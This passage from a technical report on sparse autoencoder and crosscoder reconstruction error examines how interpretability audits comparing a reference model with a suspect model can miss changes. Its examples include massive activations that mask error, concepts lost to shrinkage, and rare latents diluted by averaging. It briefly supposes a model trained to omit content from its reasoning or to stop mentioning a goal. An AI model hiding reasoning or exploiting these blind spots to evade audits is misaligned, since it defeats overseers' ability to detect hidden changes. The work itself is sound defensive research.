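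The three-part model explains the floor. A wider dictionary learns more concepts, so the first part of the error shrinks. The dense part stays because a few latents can't describe it, and the introduced error stays because a wider SAE still makes errors on the concepts it has learned. Engels and colleagues tried a slower, more careful search for the best latents on each token, with the same dictionary. This lowered the total FVU by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor choice of latents accounts for little of the nonlinear error.

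The floor is extrapolated from dictionaries of up to about a million latents, and it applies at one level of sparsity. Allowing more latents to fire lowers the error. At some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat with width. But if an auditor keeps the sparsity fixed, the fit suggests that nearly a fifth of the variance at this layer will stay outside the comparison at any practical width.

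Larger SAEs also fail on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's errors well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant, though the predictions were worse when the two sizes were far apart. By the fitted curve, the part of the error that doesn't shrink as SAEs grow makes up about 60% of the total at 16,384 latents and 85% at a million. If that part is about the same on a given token at every width, a token with a large error in a small SAE will keep most of it in a larger one. On individual tokens, the linear error fell as width increased, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly the same. So if a small SAE badly reconstructs the tokens that matter to an audit, a larger SAE from the same family probably will too.

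### The 2024 dispute over harmful errors

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions changed the model's next-token probabilities much more than replacing them with random points at the same distance from the original activations. Gurnee therefore called the reconstruction errors pathological and concluded that they were systematic rather than random, but did not know what caused them.

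Whether the comparison is fair depends on how the random points are chosen. Gurnee chose them equally in all directions, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and a model may hardly respond to changes in directions where its activations vary little. Heimersheim and Mendel tried to correct for this by generating random activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moving the original activation towards them. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, pointed out that this correction went too far. A step from $x$ towards another activation $x'$ has the direction $x' - x$, so it also removes some of the information in the original activation, which is especially disruptive.

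Lee and Heimersheim stepped along the difference between two other activations, $x_1 - x_2$, which leaves the original in place. They tried both real activations and random ones that matched the real covariance, on about 2 million tokens. Steps of either kind usually changed the output about as much as an SAE error of the same length. At layer 6 the match was close for SAEs of every sparsity, but a gap remained at some other layers. Engels and colleagues say that the effect disappears, which slightly overstates the layer-by-layer results.

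The fairer baseline shows that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but they still affect the model. If activations are sums of concepts, the difference between two activations consists of the concepts that only one of them has. An SAE error then disturbs the model about as much as a random exchange of concepts of the same length, so an auditor should not expect later layers to ignore it. The effect also depends on how the SAE was trained. For SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation along the error direction had little effect up to a distance of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

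### Missing concepts or a cancelled distortion

Adding the error back to the reconstruction always restores the model's original behavior, because $\hat{x} + e$ is exactly $x$. Researchers disagree about what the error contributes. It may carry concepts that later layers depend on, or the reconstruction may be an unnatural input that disrupts later layers, and the error may cancel that distortion. An auditor has to distinguish these cases, because a change in the concepts could result from the anomaly, while a change in the distortion may only reflect how the SAE encodes the activation.

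Some evidence suggests that sums of latents are unnatural inputs. Real GPT-2 activations sit on a kind of plateau, where small disturbances barely change the output. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial activations built from latents lacked this plateau, even when their statistics and geometry resembled those of real ones.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* looked for a specific function of the error in Gemma 2 2B, using a grammar task in which the model has to continue a phrase such as "The girls that the assistants hate" with a verb that agrees with "girls". The researchers replaced the error terms at the last word with their dataset averages in every layer except the final two. This lowered the score to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every latent and error term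 averaged. They then restored the original value of the single most important latent, which represents a plural subject at layer 18, and the score did not change. Restoring as few as three latents from layers 16 to 21 brought it back to 1.

The information in the early error terms therefore seems to reach the verb through latents that later SAEs capture. The researchers' main hypothesis is that the model computes some concepts gradually over several layers, and that the unfinished stages end up in the error. They also consider that the error may contain ordinary missed concepts or leftover duplicates of concepts. They trained linear classifiers on the error to find out what it represents, but the results were inconclusive.

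Distortion could produce the same result. Averaging the errors gives the middle layers an unnatural input, which could stop them from computing the plural latents, and restoring those latents by hand would then repair the output. But another test in the study is harder to explain this way. Replacing an important error term with the one from an otherwise matching sentence whose subject had the other number generally pushed the model towards the other verb form. A correction that only cancelled the distortion in one sentence should not have this effect in another, so the error must contain information about the subject.

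Even so, the error can contain part of a concept that the SAE already has in its dictionary. Suppose the SAE has a latent for plural subjects, but its activation is always 10% too low. The missing tenth goes into the error, where it appears only when the subject is plural, and it pushes the model towards a plural verb if someone moves it to another sentence.

Li found evidence in Pythia-70M that changes in reconstruction error can partly cancel changes in the reconstruction. Li used two methods to predict how removing one latent would change the latents at the next layer. The first kept the set of active latents fixed, and its predictions had a median relative error of 0.739. The second let latents become active or inactive, which reduced the prediction error to 0.121. But when Li wrote the predicted latents back into the model, the second method was worse at predicting the model's choice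 of verb form. The latents that had become active or inactive changed the reconstruction more than the model's own activation had changed. The reconstruction error must therefore have offset the excess, as in the earlier example of a latent crossing its threshold.

Each explanation therefore seems to account for part of the error. Koriagin and colleagues' second SAE helped so much on Russian text that the first must have missed usable concepts, and Li's latents could overshoot only if the error also compensated for the SAE's jumps. Restoring the linear and nonlinear error separately in the grammar task would show which kind matters there. Engels and colleagues' measurements of overall loss suggest that both would matter.

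### When a low FVU hides a large error

Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that an FVU close to zero can be badly misleading about how much the reconstruction misses. Many models produce *massive activations*, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates on a few tokens, so a single direction can hold most of the variance. In the middle layers of the language models they studied, the direction with the most variance held between 70% and 99.9% of the total.

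They call the variance outside this direction content variance. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, the reported FVU is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\, \text{FVU}_{\text{dominant}} + (1 - w_1)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is nearly zero and the content FVU is about $1/(1 - w_1)$ times the reported FVU. This formula matched measurements on language models to within 0.2%.

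The clearest illustration comes from a vision model, DINOv2-base, in which one direction holds 96.2% of the variance. SAEs trained on it had a total fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) of 0.013. Their content FVU, which excludes that direction, was 0.343, about 26 times as high. The gap can be larger in language models. SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the content variance, so their content FVU was about 890 times their total FVU. An auditor who saw only the 99.96% figure would conclude that the error contained almost nothing, although it included a third of the variance outside the dominant direction.

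Only some public SAEs have this problem. The median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 for Qwen Scope, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. Engels and colleagues used Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so massive activations probably had little effect on their figures. Qwen Scope's ratio fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, which the Qwen Scope developers had also excluded from training.

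Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards corrects the measurement, but much of the error remains. On tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAEs for three of the language models used about 63 of their 64 active latents at least partly to rebuild that direction. Removing it frees those latents to represent other concepts. This lowered the content error by 33.9% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested.

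The model may not use all of the content variance. *ReSAE* (2026) replaced activations at several layers at once and found that SAEs which explained less of the variance preserved the model's predictions better. An SAE can also miss concepts despite a fairly good FVU, as in the earlier experiment with 3,200 equally common directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four SAE designs when some directions were much more common than others. All four explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered only 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%.

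The error also varies with the layer and the text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents on its own task prompts and found that the FVU ranged from 0.06 at layer 0 to 0.53 at layer 22. An auditor could not have learned from a published average over web text that the layer 22 SAE left out more than half of the variance on those prompts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) found that inputs unlike a model's training data need more latents to describe them and often leave a larger error. Prompts that reproduce a rare training anomaly may well be such inputs, so an auditor should measure the FVU on them before relying on a comparison of latents.

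## Comparing the reconstruction errors of two models

An auditor who has measured the FVU of both models on suitable prompts knows how long their errors are on average, but not whether the two models make the same errors. Suppose both models have the same total variance $V$ and the same FVU, $\varphi$. The average squared length of the difference between their errors is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2 = 2\varphi V(1-\rho), \qquad \rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\text{ref}} \cdot e^{\text{sus}}\right]}{\varphi V}$$

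Here $\rho$ is 1 if the errors agree on every token and 0 if they are unrelated. With an FVU of 0.059 in both models, the difference is 1.2% of the variance at $\rho = 0.9$ and 11.8% at $\rho = 0$. Even 1.2% can matter, as in the earlier three-dimensional example.

Chen and colleagues measured FVUs of about this size with their SAE: 0.0592 on the original Qwen3-1.7B, 0.0588 on a copy trained on example answers, and 0.0593 on a copy trained with GRPO. They argue that the FVU would have risen if training had moved the activations into directions that the SAE could not represent. Because an average could hide a failure to reconstruct the change itself, they also compared the models token by token, on about 12,800 tokens. GRPO had moved the activations by an average distance of 25.5, and training on example answers had moved them by 41.9. For GRPO, the difference between the reconstructions had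 3.0 times the squared length of the true change, and its cosine similarity with the true change was only 0.26. For training on example answers, the corresponding figures were 1.9 and 0.32.

These figures also give the size of the change in the error. If $k$ is the ratio of squared lengths and $\theta$ the angle between $r$ and $\Delta x$, then

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta x \rVert^2} = 1 + k - 2\sqrt{k}\,\cos\theta$$

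If the averages described one typical token, this would come to about 3.1 for GRPO and 2.0 for training on examples. The errors changed more than the activations did, but the FVU changed only in the fourth decimal place.

### The procedure

To compare the errors themselves, the auditor can take six steps:

1. Run the same text through both models, token for token, and record the activations at one layer. If the text includes answers, use one fixed set of answers for both models.
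2. Encode and decode each activation with the same dictionary, and compute $e^{\text{ref}}$ and $e^{\text{sus}}$.
3. Subtract them to get $\Delta e$ for every token.
4. Compare the size of $\Delta e$ with the size of $\Delta x$.
5. Look for structure in $\Delta e$.
6. Add $\Delta e$ to the activations of a running model and measure what happens to its output.

In step 2, the auditor has to encode the two activations separately because the encoder is not linear. Feeding $\Delta x$ into a dictionary trained on ordinary activations, as Prasanth K did, is less work, but the resulting error is a different quantity from $\Delta e$. Both models should also run on the same type of hardware. When Chen and colleagues encoded the same model on two types of GPU, their measure of distance between models shifted by 0.03 to 0.037, about as much as it does between two training runs with different random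 seeds.

For step 4, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, use a measure that they call recovered energy:

$$q = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \Delta e \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \Delta x \rVert^2}$$

$q$ is 1 if the reconstructions capture the change perfectly and 0 if they don't change at all. A negative value means the auditor would have described the change better by assuming nothing had changed. Chen and colleagues' averages imply values of about −2.1 and −1.0.

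Aleksandrov and colleagues made these measurements on a single model, the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, under different prompts, so the differences come from the input rather than from training. They compared a plain instruction for classifying toxic comments with three optimised replacements. GEPA rewrites the instruction in ordinary words, prompt tuning adds learned vectors at the input, and prefix tuning adds them to the attention computation in every layer. At the last layer, $q$ was 0.62 for GEPA, 0.58 for prefix tuning and 0.42 for prompt tuning. Since $q$ could be negative in early layers, they used the SAE's version of the change only in late layers.

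A low $q$ can occur without a hidden concept. When a latent crosses its threshold, the reconstruction jumps and the error jumps in the opposite direction, which will happen between almost any two models. The auditor therefore needs to know how large $\Delta e$ is between models that differ only in ordinary ways, ideally several reruns of the same training without the anomaly. Chen and colleagues prove a limit on what such reruns can show. Suppose the suspect model lies further from each of $k$ clean reruns than any two of the reruns lie from each other. If the suspect model were just another run, this would happen with a probability of at most $1/(k+1)$, and no stronger guarantee is possible however far away it lies. Reaching the usual 5% level takes 19 reruns, which is feasible for a small model but not for a frontier one.

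### Looking for structure in the difference

A concept missing from the dictionary should push $\Delta e$ in a consistent direction wherever the concept occurs. The auditor can look for such directions with principal component analysis, which finds the few directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) shows how much a few directions can contain. It compared a base model that was right 36.3% of the time on a task with a fine-tuned version that did far better. Copying the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model within a plane already known to be relevant to the task raised accuracy only to 37.3%. Copying them along the 16 main directions of the difference between the two models' activations brought the base model to 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned model's performance. An auditor who had looked only at the familiar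 plane would have missed nearly all of the change. The experiment used the whole difference $\Delta x$, but the same analysis works on $\Delta e$.

However, structure is easy to find even when nothing of interest has happened. Aleksandrov and colleagues included a placebo, a prompt padded with filler to the same length, which made the model slightly worse at the task. At layer 6, the average shift accounted for 95% of the squared length of the change under the placebo, compared with 96% to 98% under the three useful prompts. At layer 18, the remainder after removing the average was spread over about as many directions under the placebo as under the useful prompts. The dominant direction also had little effect. Adding the average shift from prefix tuning to one position in the original model did no better than adding a random vector of the same length.

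Another option is a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from $\Delta e$ whether a prompt resembles the anomalous episodes. The auditor should test it on new prompts and train a second probe on the difference between two unaffected models. Two kinds of text usually produce somewhat different errors even when neither model is affected, so only an advantage over the second probe counts. Training a probe on one model's activations and applying it to the other's is a poor substitute. When Aleksandrov and colleagues did this across prompts, a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original activations dropped to between 0.16 and 0.73 on the changed ones, and the placebo also lowered its score. Probes retrained on the changed activations scored 0.74 to 0.80, so those activations still contained the information in a slightly different form.

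The auditor can also train a second dictionary on $\Delta e$, as Koriagin and colleagues did on the error of a single model. Some of its latents will probably record the first dictionary's jumps. These should be easy to recognise, because a jump in latent $i$ leaves an error along $d_i$, which is already in the first dictionary. A latent in the second dictionary that fires on related passages and points away from every $d_i$ is a better candidate for a missed concept.

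### Testing the effect on the output

Patching means replacing an activation in a running model with another activation and letting the later layers continue from the new one. The usual measure of its effect is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. If a patch brings one model's output closer to another's, the auditor can report what fraction of the divergence it removed.

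Aleksandrov and colleagues used patching at layer 20 to compare the true change with the SAE's reconstruction of it. When they patched between GEPA and prompt tuning, in both directions, the true change removed 92% of the divergence and the SAE's reconstruction removed 87%. Between GEPA and prefix tuning, the figures were 83% and 71%. Patching only the 128 latents that changed most removed 69% of the divergence for the first pair and 54% for the second.

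The SAE's version was thus 85% to 95% as effective as the true change, although the recovered energy at the last layer was only 0.42 to 0.62. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different layers and separately trained prompts. Still, it suggests that much of $\Delta e$ had little effect on the output in this case, and that an auditor who looks only at its size will overestimate what the dictionary missed.

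### Swapping the errors of a base model and a chat model

Minder and colleagues ran this kind of test on two models that differ in training, the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of 26, one with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. They had the chat model answer 512 user requests from a public dataset. Then they ran the chat model on these conversations, replacing its layer-13 activations with a mixture of the two models' activations, and measured the KL divergence from the normal chat model.

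Three of the mixtures matter here. With the chat model as the suspect model, they are:

| Intervention | Activation given to the chat model | The same, starting from the base model | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $x^{\text{ref}}$ | $x^{\text{ref}}$ | $r + \Delta e$ |
| All | $\hat{x}^{\text{sus}} + e^{\text{ref}}$ | $x^{\text{ref}} + r$ | $\Delta e$ |
| Error | $\hat{x}^{\text{ref}} + e^{\text{sus}}$ | $x^{\text{ref}} + \Delta e$ | $r$ |

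The None condition sets the gap to be closed. The All condition replaces everything the crosscoder captured with the chat model's version and keeps the base model's error. The Error condition keeps the base model's version of what the crosscoder captured and replaces the error with the chat model's.

Over full responses, All reduced the divergence by 59%, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders, and Error reduced it slightly more. The part of the activation that no latent describes was therefore at least as effective as all 73,728 latents together at making the base model's activations produce chat behaviour.

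The results were different on the second to tenth tokens of a response, where the divergence was more than three times the average for the whole response. There, All reduced the divergence by 78%, and Error did more than twice as badly. The researchers left out the first token to keep the comparison fair to another intervention. The likely reason for the difference is that the crosscoders had learned the opening of a conversation especially well. About 40% of the chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder fired mainly on the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, which appear in every chat. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's on those markers alone brought the output at least as close to the chat model's as adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents did.

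The result for full responses is more relevant to auditing a leaked chain of thought, because a model that has learned to leave something out of its reasoning may do so hundreds of tokens into an answer, where the crosscoders captured less of the difference between the two models.

The result for All also measures more directly what a reading of the latents would miss. All lacks only $\Delta e$, and without it 41% of the gap remained over full responses and 22% on the early tokens. General chat training had produced a large change, and the comparison flagged many latents, so this was not a false null. The result shows that an important share of a behavioural difference can lie outside a dictionary trained on both models. It does not show whether a small, narrow change can lie there entirely.

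### Is the information in the error really uncaptured?

The reductions from All and Error add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of a whole. This is partly because the divergence grows with the square of a small change. A patch that covers half the distance to the target therefore removes three quarters of the divergence, and the reductions from two such patches would add up to 150%.

The same approximation gives a rough estimate of how much the two parts overlap. With the whole gap set to 1 and vectors measured by their effect on the output, All leaves a gap of $\lVert \Delta e \rVert^2 = 0.41$, and Error leaves $\lVert r \rVert^2$ of about the same size. Since the squared length of $r + \Delta e$ must be 1, the cross term $2\,r \cdot \Delta e$ is about 0.18, which suggests that the reconstruction and the error push the output partly in the same direction. Base and chat models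 are too far apart for the approximation to be accurate, but an overlap would make sense if some of the error consisted of concepts that the crosscoder had already partly captured.

A crosscoder can produce such errors because each of its latents has one strength for both models. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction $d$, of length 1. On one token its strength is 1 in the base model and 2 in the chat model, and on another token it is 2 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. A single shared latent fits both models best with a strength of 1.5 on each token. The two reconstructions are then identical, so $r = 0$, and the error terms differ by $d$ on the first token and by $-d$ on the second. The whole difference between the models is in the error terms even though the dictionary contains the concept, so a bigger dictionary is the wrong remedy. An ordinary SAE with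 a latent for $d$, applied to each model separately, would show the strengths of 1 and 2.

An error term partly corrects its own reconstruction, so pairing one model's reconstruction with the other's error, as both All and Error do, could also do damage in itself. Their scores may therefore understate what each part contributes. A useful control would replace $\Delta e$ with the error difference from an unrelated token, scaled to the same length. If that also closed much of the gap, the chat model would be responding to something general about its reconstruction errors rather than to what they contain on that token.

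The experiment would separate the explanations more directly if it split the error, before the swap, into the linear and nonlinear parts that Engels and colleagues defined. The linear part is roughly the concepts the SAE missed, and the nonlinear part is roughly the SAE's own mistakes. For a crosscoder, the linear map should take both models' activations as input, because the encoder does. The experiment would then have two versions of Error, one that swaps only the linear part and one that swaps only the nonlinear part.

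If the linear part accounted for most of the effect on chat behaviour, that behaviour would probably depend on concepts the crosscoder had missed, and the auditor should look for new directions. A mostly nonlinear effect would more likely mean that the crosscoder had the right concepts but the wrong strengths. The split is imperfect because a latent that is always 10% too weak leaves an error that a linear map can often predict. To deal with this, the auditor can first remove the part of $\Delta e$ that is predictable from the strengths of the active latents, then split only the rest.

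Engels and colleagues swapped the two kinds of error in and out of a single model. Nobody appears to have published the same experiment for a pair of models, so it is unclear how much of the information in Minder and colleagues' error terms was uncaptured. An auditor who reads only a list of changed latents misses that information either way.

### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

Minder and colleagues developed their method mainly to catch the two kinds of false positive that the L1 penalty causes.

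When the penalty shrinks a weaker reference direction to zero, they call it *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept contributes a length $a$ to the reference activation and $A$ to the suspect activation. The crosscoder reconstructs lengths $c^{\text{ref}}$ and $c^{\text{sus}}$. With a squared reconstruction loss and a penalty of weight $\mu$, training minimises

$$(a - c^{\text{ref}})^2 + (A - c^{\text{sus}})^2 + \mu\,(c^{\text{ref}} + c^{\text{sus}})$$

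The best choice is $c^{\text{ref}} = \max(0,\, a - \mu/2)$ and $c^{\text{sus}} = \max(0,\, A - \mu/2)$. With $\mu = 1$, $a = 0.45$ and $A = 1.5$, this gives $c^{\text{ref}} = 0$ and $c^{\text{sus}} = 1$. The latent then looks specific to the suspect model by its relative norm, while the reference model's 0.45 ends up in its error term.

*Latent decoupling* leaves the concept in the reconstruction but splits it between two latents. A shared latent with direction $d$ in both models and strength $f$ has an L1 penalty of $f(\lVert d \rVert + \lVert d \rVert)$. Two separate latents with strength $f$, one for only the reference model and one for only the suspect model, have the same total penalty, so the L1 penalty does not favor the shared latent. BatchTopK does favor it, because it limits the number of active latents and the shared latent uses one instead of two.

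The L1 crosscoder contained 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly on different text. Those pairs may interest an auditor because they suggest that the chat model uses an old concept in new places.

The researchers call their check with the multiple $\beta_j$ *latent scaling*. It works for any set of target vectors $y$, not only for the activations:

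$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_{t} \lVert \beta\, f_j(t)\, d_j^{\text{sus}} - y(t) \rVert^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_j(t)\; d_j^{\text{sus}} \cdot y(t)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{sus}} \rVert^2 \sum_t f_j(t)^2}$$

Suppose the latent's activation is always 0 or 1 and its direction has length 1. Then $\beta_j$ is the strength of the concept in the targets times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires.

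Using different targets separates the two problems. For the *error ratio*, $\nu_j^{\varepsilon}$, the target is each model's reconstruction error with latent $j$'s own contribution added back, and the ratio is again $\beta_j^{\text{ref}} / \beta_j^{\text{sus}}$. In the shrinkage example, the targets contain the concept at lengths 0.45 and 1.5, so the ratio is 0.3. For the *reconstruction ratio*, $\nu_j^{r}$, the targets are the two reconstructions. A high value means that other latents supply the concept in the reference model, which is the sign of decoupling. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as specific to the chat model if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5, so the latent in the example fails because its error ratio is 0.3.

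They repeated the analysis on other pairs of models. The table shows how many latents had a relative norm of at least 0.9, and how many of these were false according to latent scaling with a looser limit of 0.6.

| Suspect model | L1: suspect-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: suspect-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
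| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

Patching experiments support the distinction. The researchers ranked 3,176 latents from each Gemma chat crosscoder by relative norm and added either the top or the bottom half to the base model's activations. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half reduced the early-token divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the half selected this way did nearly as well as BatchTopK's top half.

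### From false positives to false nulls

The formula for complete shrinkage also implies a false null, although Minder and colleagues do not test for one. With $\mu = 1$, the crosscoder drops any contribution of 0.5 or less. Suppose training adds a concept of length 0.45 to the suspect model, and the reference model lacks it. Both directions then shrink to zero, so no latent represents the concept and the whole change goes into $e^{\text{sus}}$. The same happens in reverse if the anomaly removes a concept of length 0.45, as it might if a model learned to stop mentioning a goal. A real latent fires at many strengths, so the cutoff applies to a weighted average over the tokens where it fires, and the crosscoder will keep a concept that is usually strong.

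BatchTopK has no such penalty, but it favours shared latents for another reason. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model, 1.2 in total, and a latent for one model that reduces it by 1.0. BatchTopK selects the shared latent, even though the other one reduces its own model's loss more. When they selected latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling.

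In the last two rows of the table, the BatchTopK crosscoder found no latent specific to the later model, even though the medical model had been trained further on medical text and the reasoning model had gone through a long period of reinforcement learning. An auditor who read only the list of model-specific latents would have reported no difference. Latent scaling was more sensitive for the medical model, where 13 latents in the same crosscoder had ratios below 0.2. For the reasoning model, no latents had ratios below 0.2 and only two had ratios below 0.4. Running the Error intervention on the reasoning pair would show whether the effects of reinforcement learning are in the error terms or in shared latents that the auditor's list leaves out.

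Latent scaling can help with this search if the auditor also applies it to the shared latents, fitting each one's direction to the two models' error terms. If a shared latent's multiple differs between the two errors, there is a change that the norms do not show. The auditor has to fit different kinds of text separately, because opposite changes cancel in the average, as they would for the two tokens with strengths of 1 and 2. The fit also works only if the latent fires on the affected tokens. If shrinkage has removed a concept from both sides of the crosscoder, there is no latent to fit, and the auditor can find the concept only by analysing $\Delta e$ directly.

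## Dead latents, rare latents and averages that dilute them

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a concept that was too rare in the dictionary's training text. This matters for an audit because an anomaly in a small share of training episodes may change only concepts that seldom occur. Even if such a concept has a latent, averaging over all tokens can shrink the measured change to almost nothing.

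### Why training neglects rare concepts

Suppose a concept adds a vector of length $a$ to the activation on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and no latent represents it. If the vector is perpendicular to the rest of the error, it adds $a^2$ to the squared error on those tokens and nothing elsewhere. Its contribution to the average loss is therefore

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = p\,a^2$$

which is also the most that a latent for this concept could save.

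With $a = 10$ and $p$ at one in a million, the saving is 0.0001. A concept of the same length on one token in a hundred would save 1, so the rare concept would have to be 100 times as long to save as much. Even representing the common concept more finely is a better use of a latent. If the existing latents leave an error of length 1 whenever the common concept occurs, removing that error saves 0.01, still 100 times as much as learning the rare concept. The sparsity penalty does not cause this, because a latent adds to the penalty only when it fires, so a rare latent adds little.

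Training also includes few examples of a rare concept. A one-in-a-million concept occurs about 100 times in 100 million tokens, and more than 99% of 4,096-token batches don't contain it. A run of 8 billion tokens, like that of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, would include about 8,000 occurrences. The 250,000 tokens of ordinary text that Kumar used would have a 22% chance of including at least one.

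Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, work out how much rarity slows learning. The average update to a concept's decoder direction is proportional to how often the concept is active. If there are $K$ concepts and each one's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, the slowest direction under plain gradient descent takes at least $K$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, partly compensates by rescaling each weight's updates, but under simplifying assumptions a factor of at least $\sqrt{K}$ remains. With a million concepts, the factor is at least a million for plain gradient descent and at least a thousand for Adam.

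Their own method divides out the frequency. On artificial data with known features, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than the standard SAEs did. The data came from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe in *SynthSAEBench*. In its standard configuration, even the rarest features have a base rate of about one in 2,000 samples. That is 500 times one in a million, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method detects features as rare as those an audit may involve.

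Dictionaries for real models also seem to miss rare concepts. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) recounts that Templeton and others (2024) found latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Templeton and others suggested that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens might take a billion latents. This makes sense if a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, because a concept a thousand times rarer is then a thousand times further down the ranking.

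Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, report a similar gap in an image model. They trained an SAE with 256 latents on bird photographs and looked for the latents that best matched each of 312 human-annotated attributes. Very few of the birds had purple underparts. For the latents that best matched this attribute, none of the four most strongly activating images showed it. The researchers say this happened because the attribute was rare, but they did not test this by varying its frequency. The SAE also had fewer latents than there were attributes, so it could not have given every attribute its own latent, however common each one was.

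### How latents die

Some latents stop learning. Under ReLU or TopK, the main loss adjusts a latent's weights only on tokens where the latent fires. If an update pushes its score below the cutoff on all the training text, the latent is dead, because the main loss can no longer raise the score.

Researchers count dead latents by running the SAE over a fixed amount of text and listing those that never fire. The count therefore depends on how much text they use, and it can include latents that fire only rarely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the latents counted as dead in some of their SAEs still fired occasionally, but far less often than once in the amount of text used for the count.

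An auxiliary loss can revive dead latents by training them to reconstruct the error the live ones leave. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested this on embeddings of medical text, with an SAE of 9,216 latents. The average number of dead latents over three training runs fell from 2,713 to 38 with 64 latents active at a time, and from 1,296 to 184 with 128 active. Resampling, an older remedy, gives a dead latent new weights that point towards an activation the SAE reconstructs badly.

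Neither the auxiliary loss nor resampling ensures that revived latents learn rare concepts. The auxiliary loss also averages over tokens, so correcting frequent errors reduces it most. Resampling can start a latent on a rare concept, but the latent then gets new examples only as often as the concept occurs.

A dictionary with no dead latents can still have poor coverage. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, a count of live latents measures how much of the dictionary is in use, not whether those latents match the model's features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested an SAE design that selects latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. It had no dead latents and the best reconstruction of any design they tried, but it recovered the true features poorly.

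### When a dead latent fires during an audit

The anomaly could involve a concept whose latent never fires on ordinary text. In that case, an auditor who removes dead latents before the comparison to shorten the list would remove the evidence. But a dead latent that fires on anomalous prompts can also be meaningless. If it stopped firing early in training, its direction may still be close to its random starting direction.

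To tell these cases apart, the auditor can measure what fraction of the squared length of the difference $\Delta x$ lies along the latent's direction on new anomalous prompts. In 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, a random direction accounts for 1/2,304 on average, or 0.04%. Even the best of 16,384 random directions accounts for less than 1%. If a previously dead latent accounts for 20%, chance is an unlikely explanation. Random directions with the same covariance as the activations will usually account for more than other random directions, so the auditor should repeat the test with them as a stricter baseline.

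### How averages dilute a rare latent

Now suppose the rare concept has a good latent. It fires on one token in a million, and the anomaly has raised its strength on those tokens from 0 to 10. Its average difference over all tokens is

$$\delta_i = 10^{-6} \times 10 = 0.00001$$

With the reporting cutoff of 0.2 from the earlier example, the comparison would flag this latent only if its strength changed by 200,000.

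The table compares the rare latent with a common one that fires on one token in a hundred and has drifted up by 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the anomaly. In the last row, the auditor has chosen prompts in which the rare concept occurs on one token in ten.

| Statistic | Rare latent | Common latent |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference over all tokens | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Average over tokens where the latent fires in either model | 10 | 0.1 |
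| Largest difference on any token | 10 | 0.1 |
| Average over chosen prompts | 1 | 0.001 |

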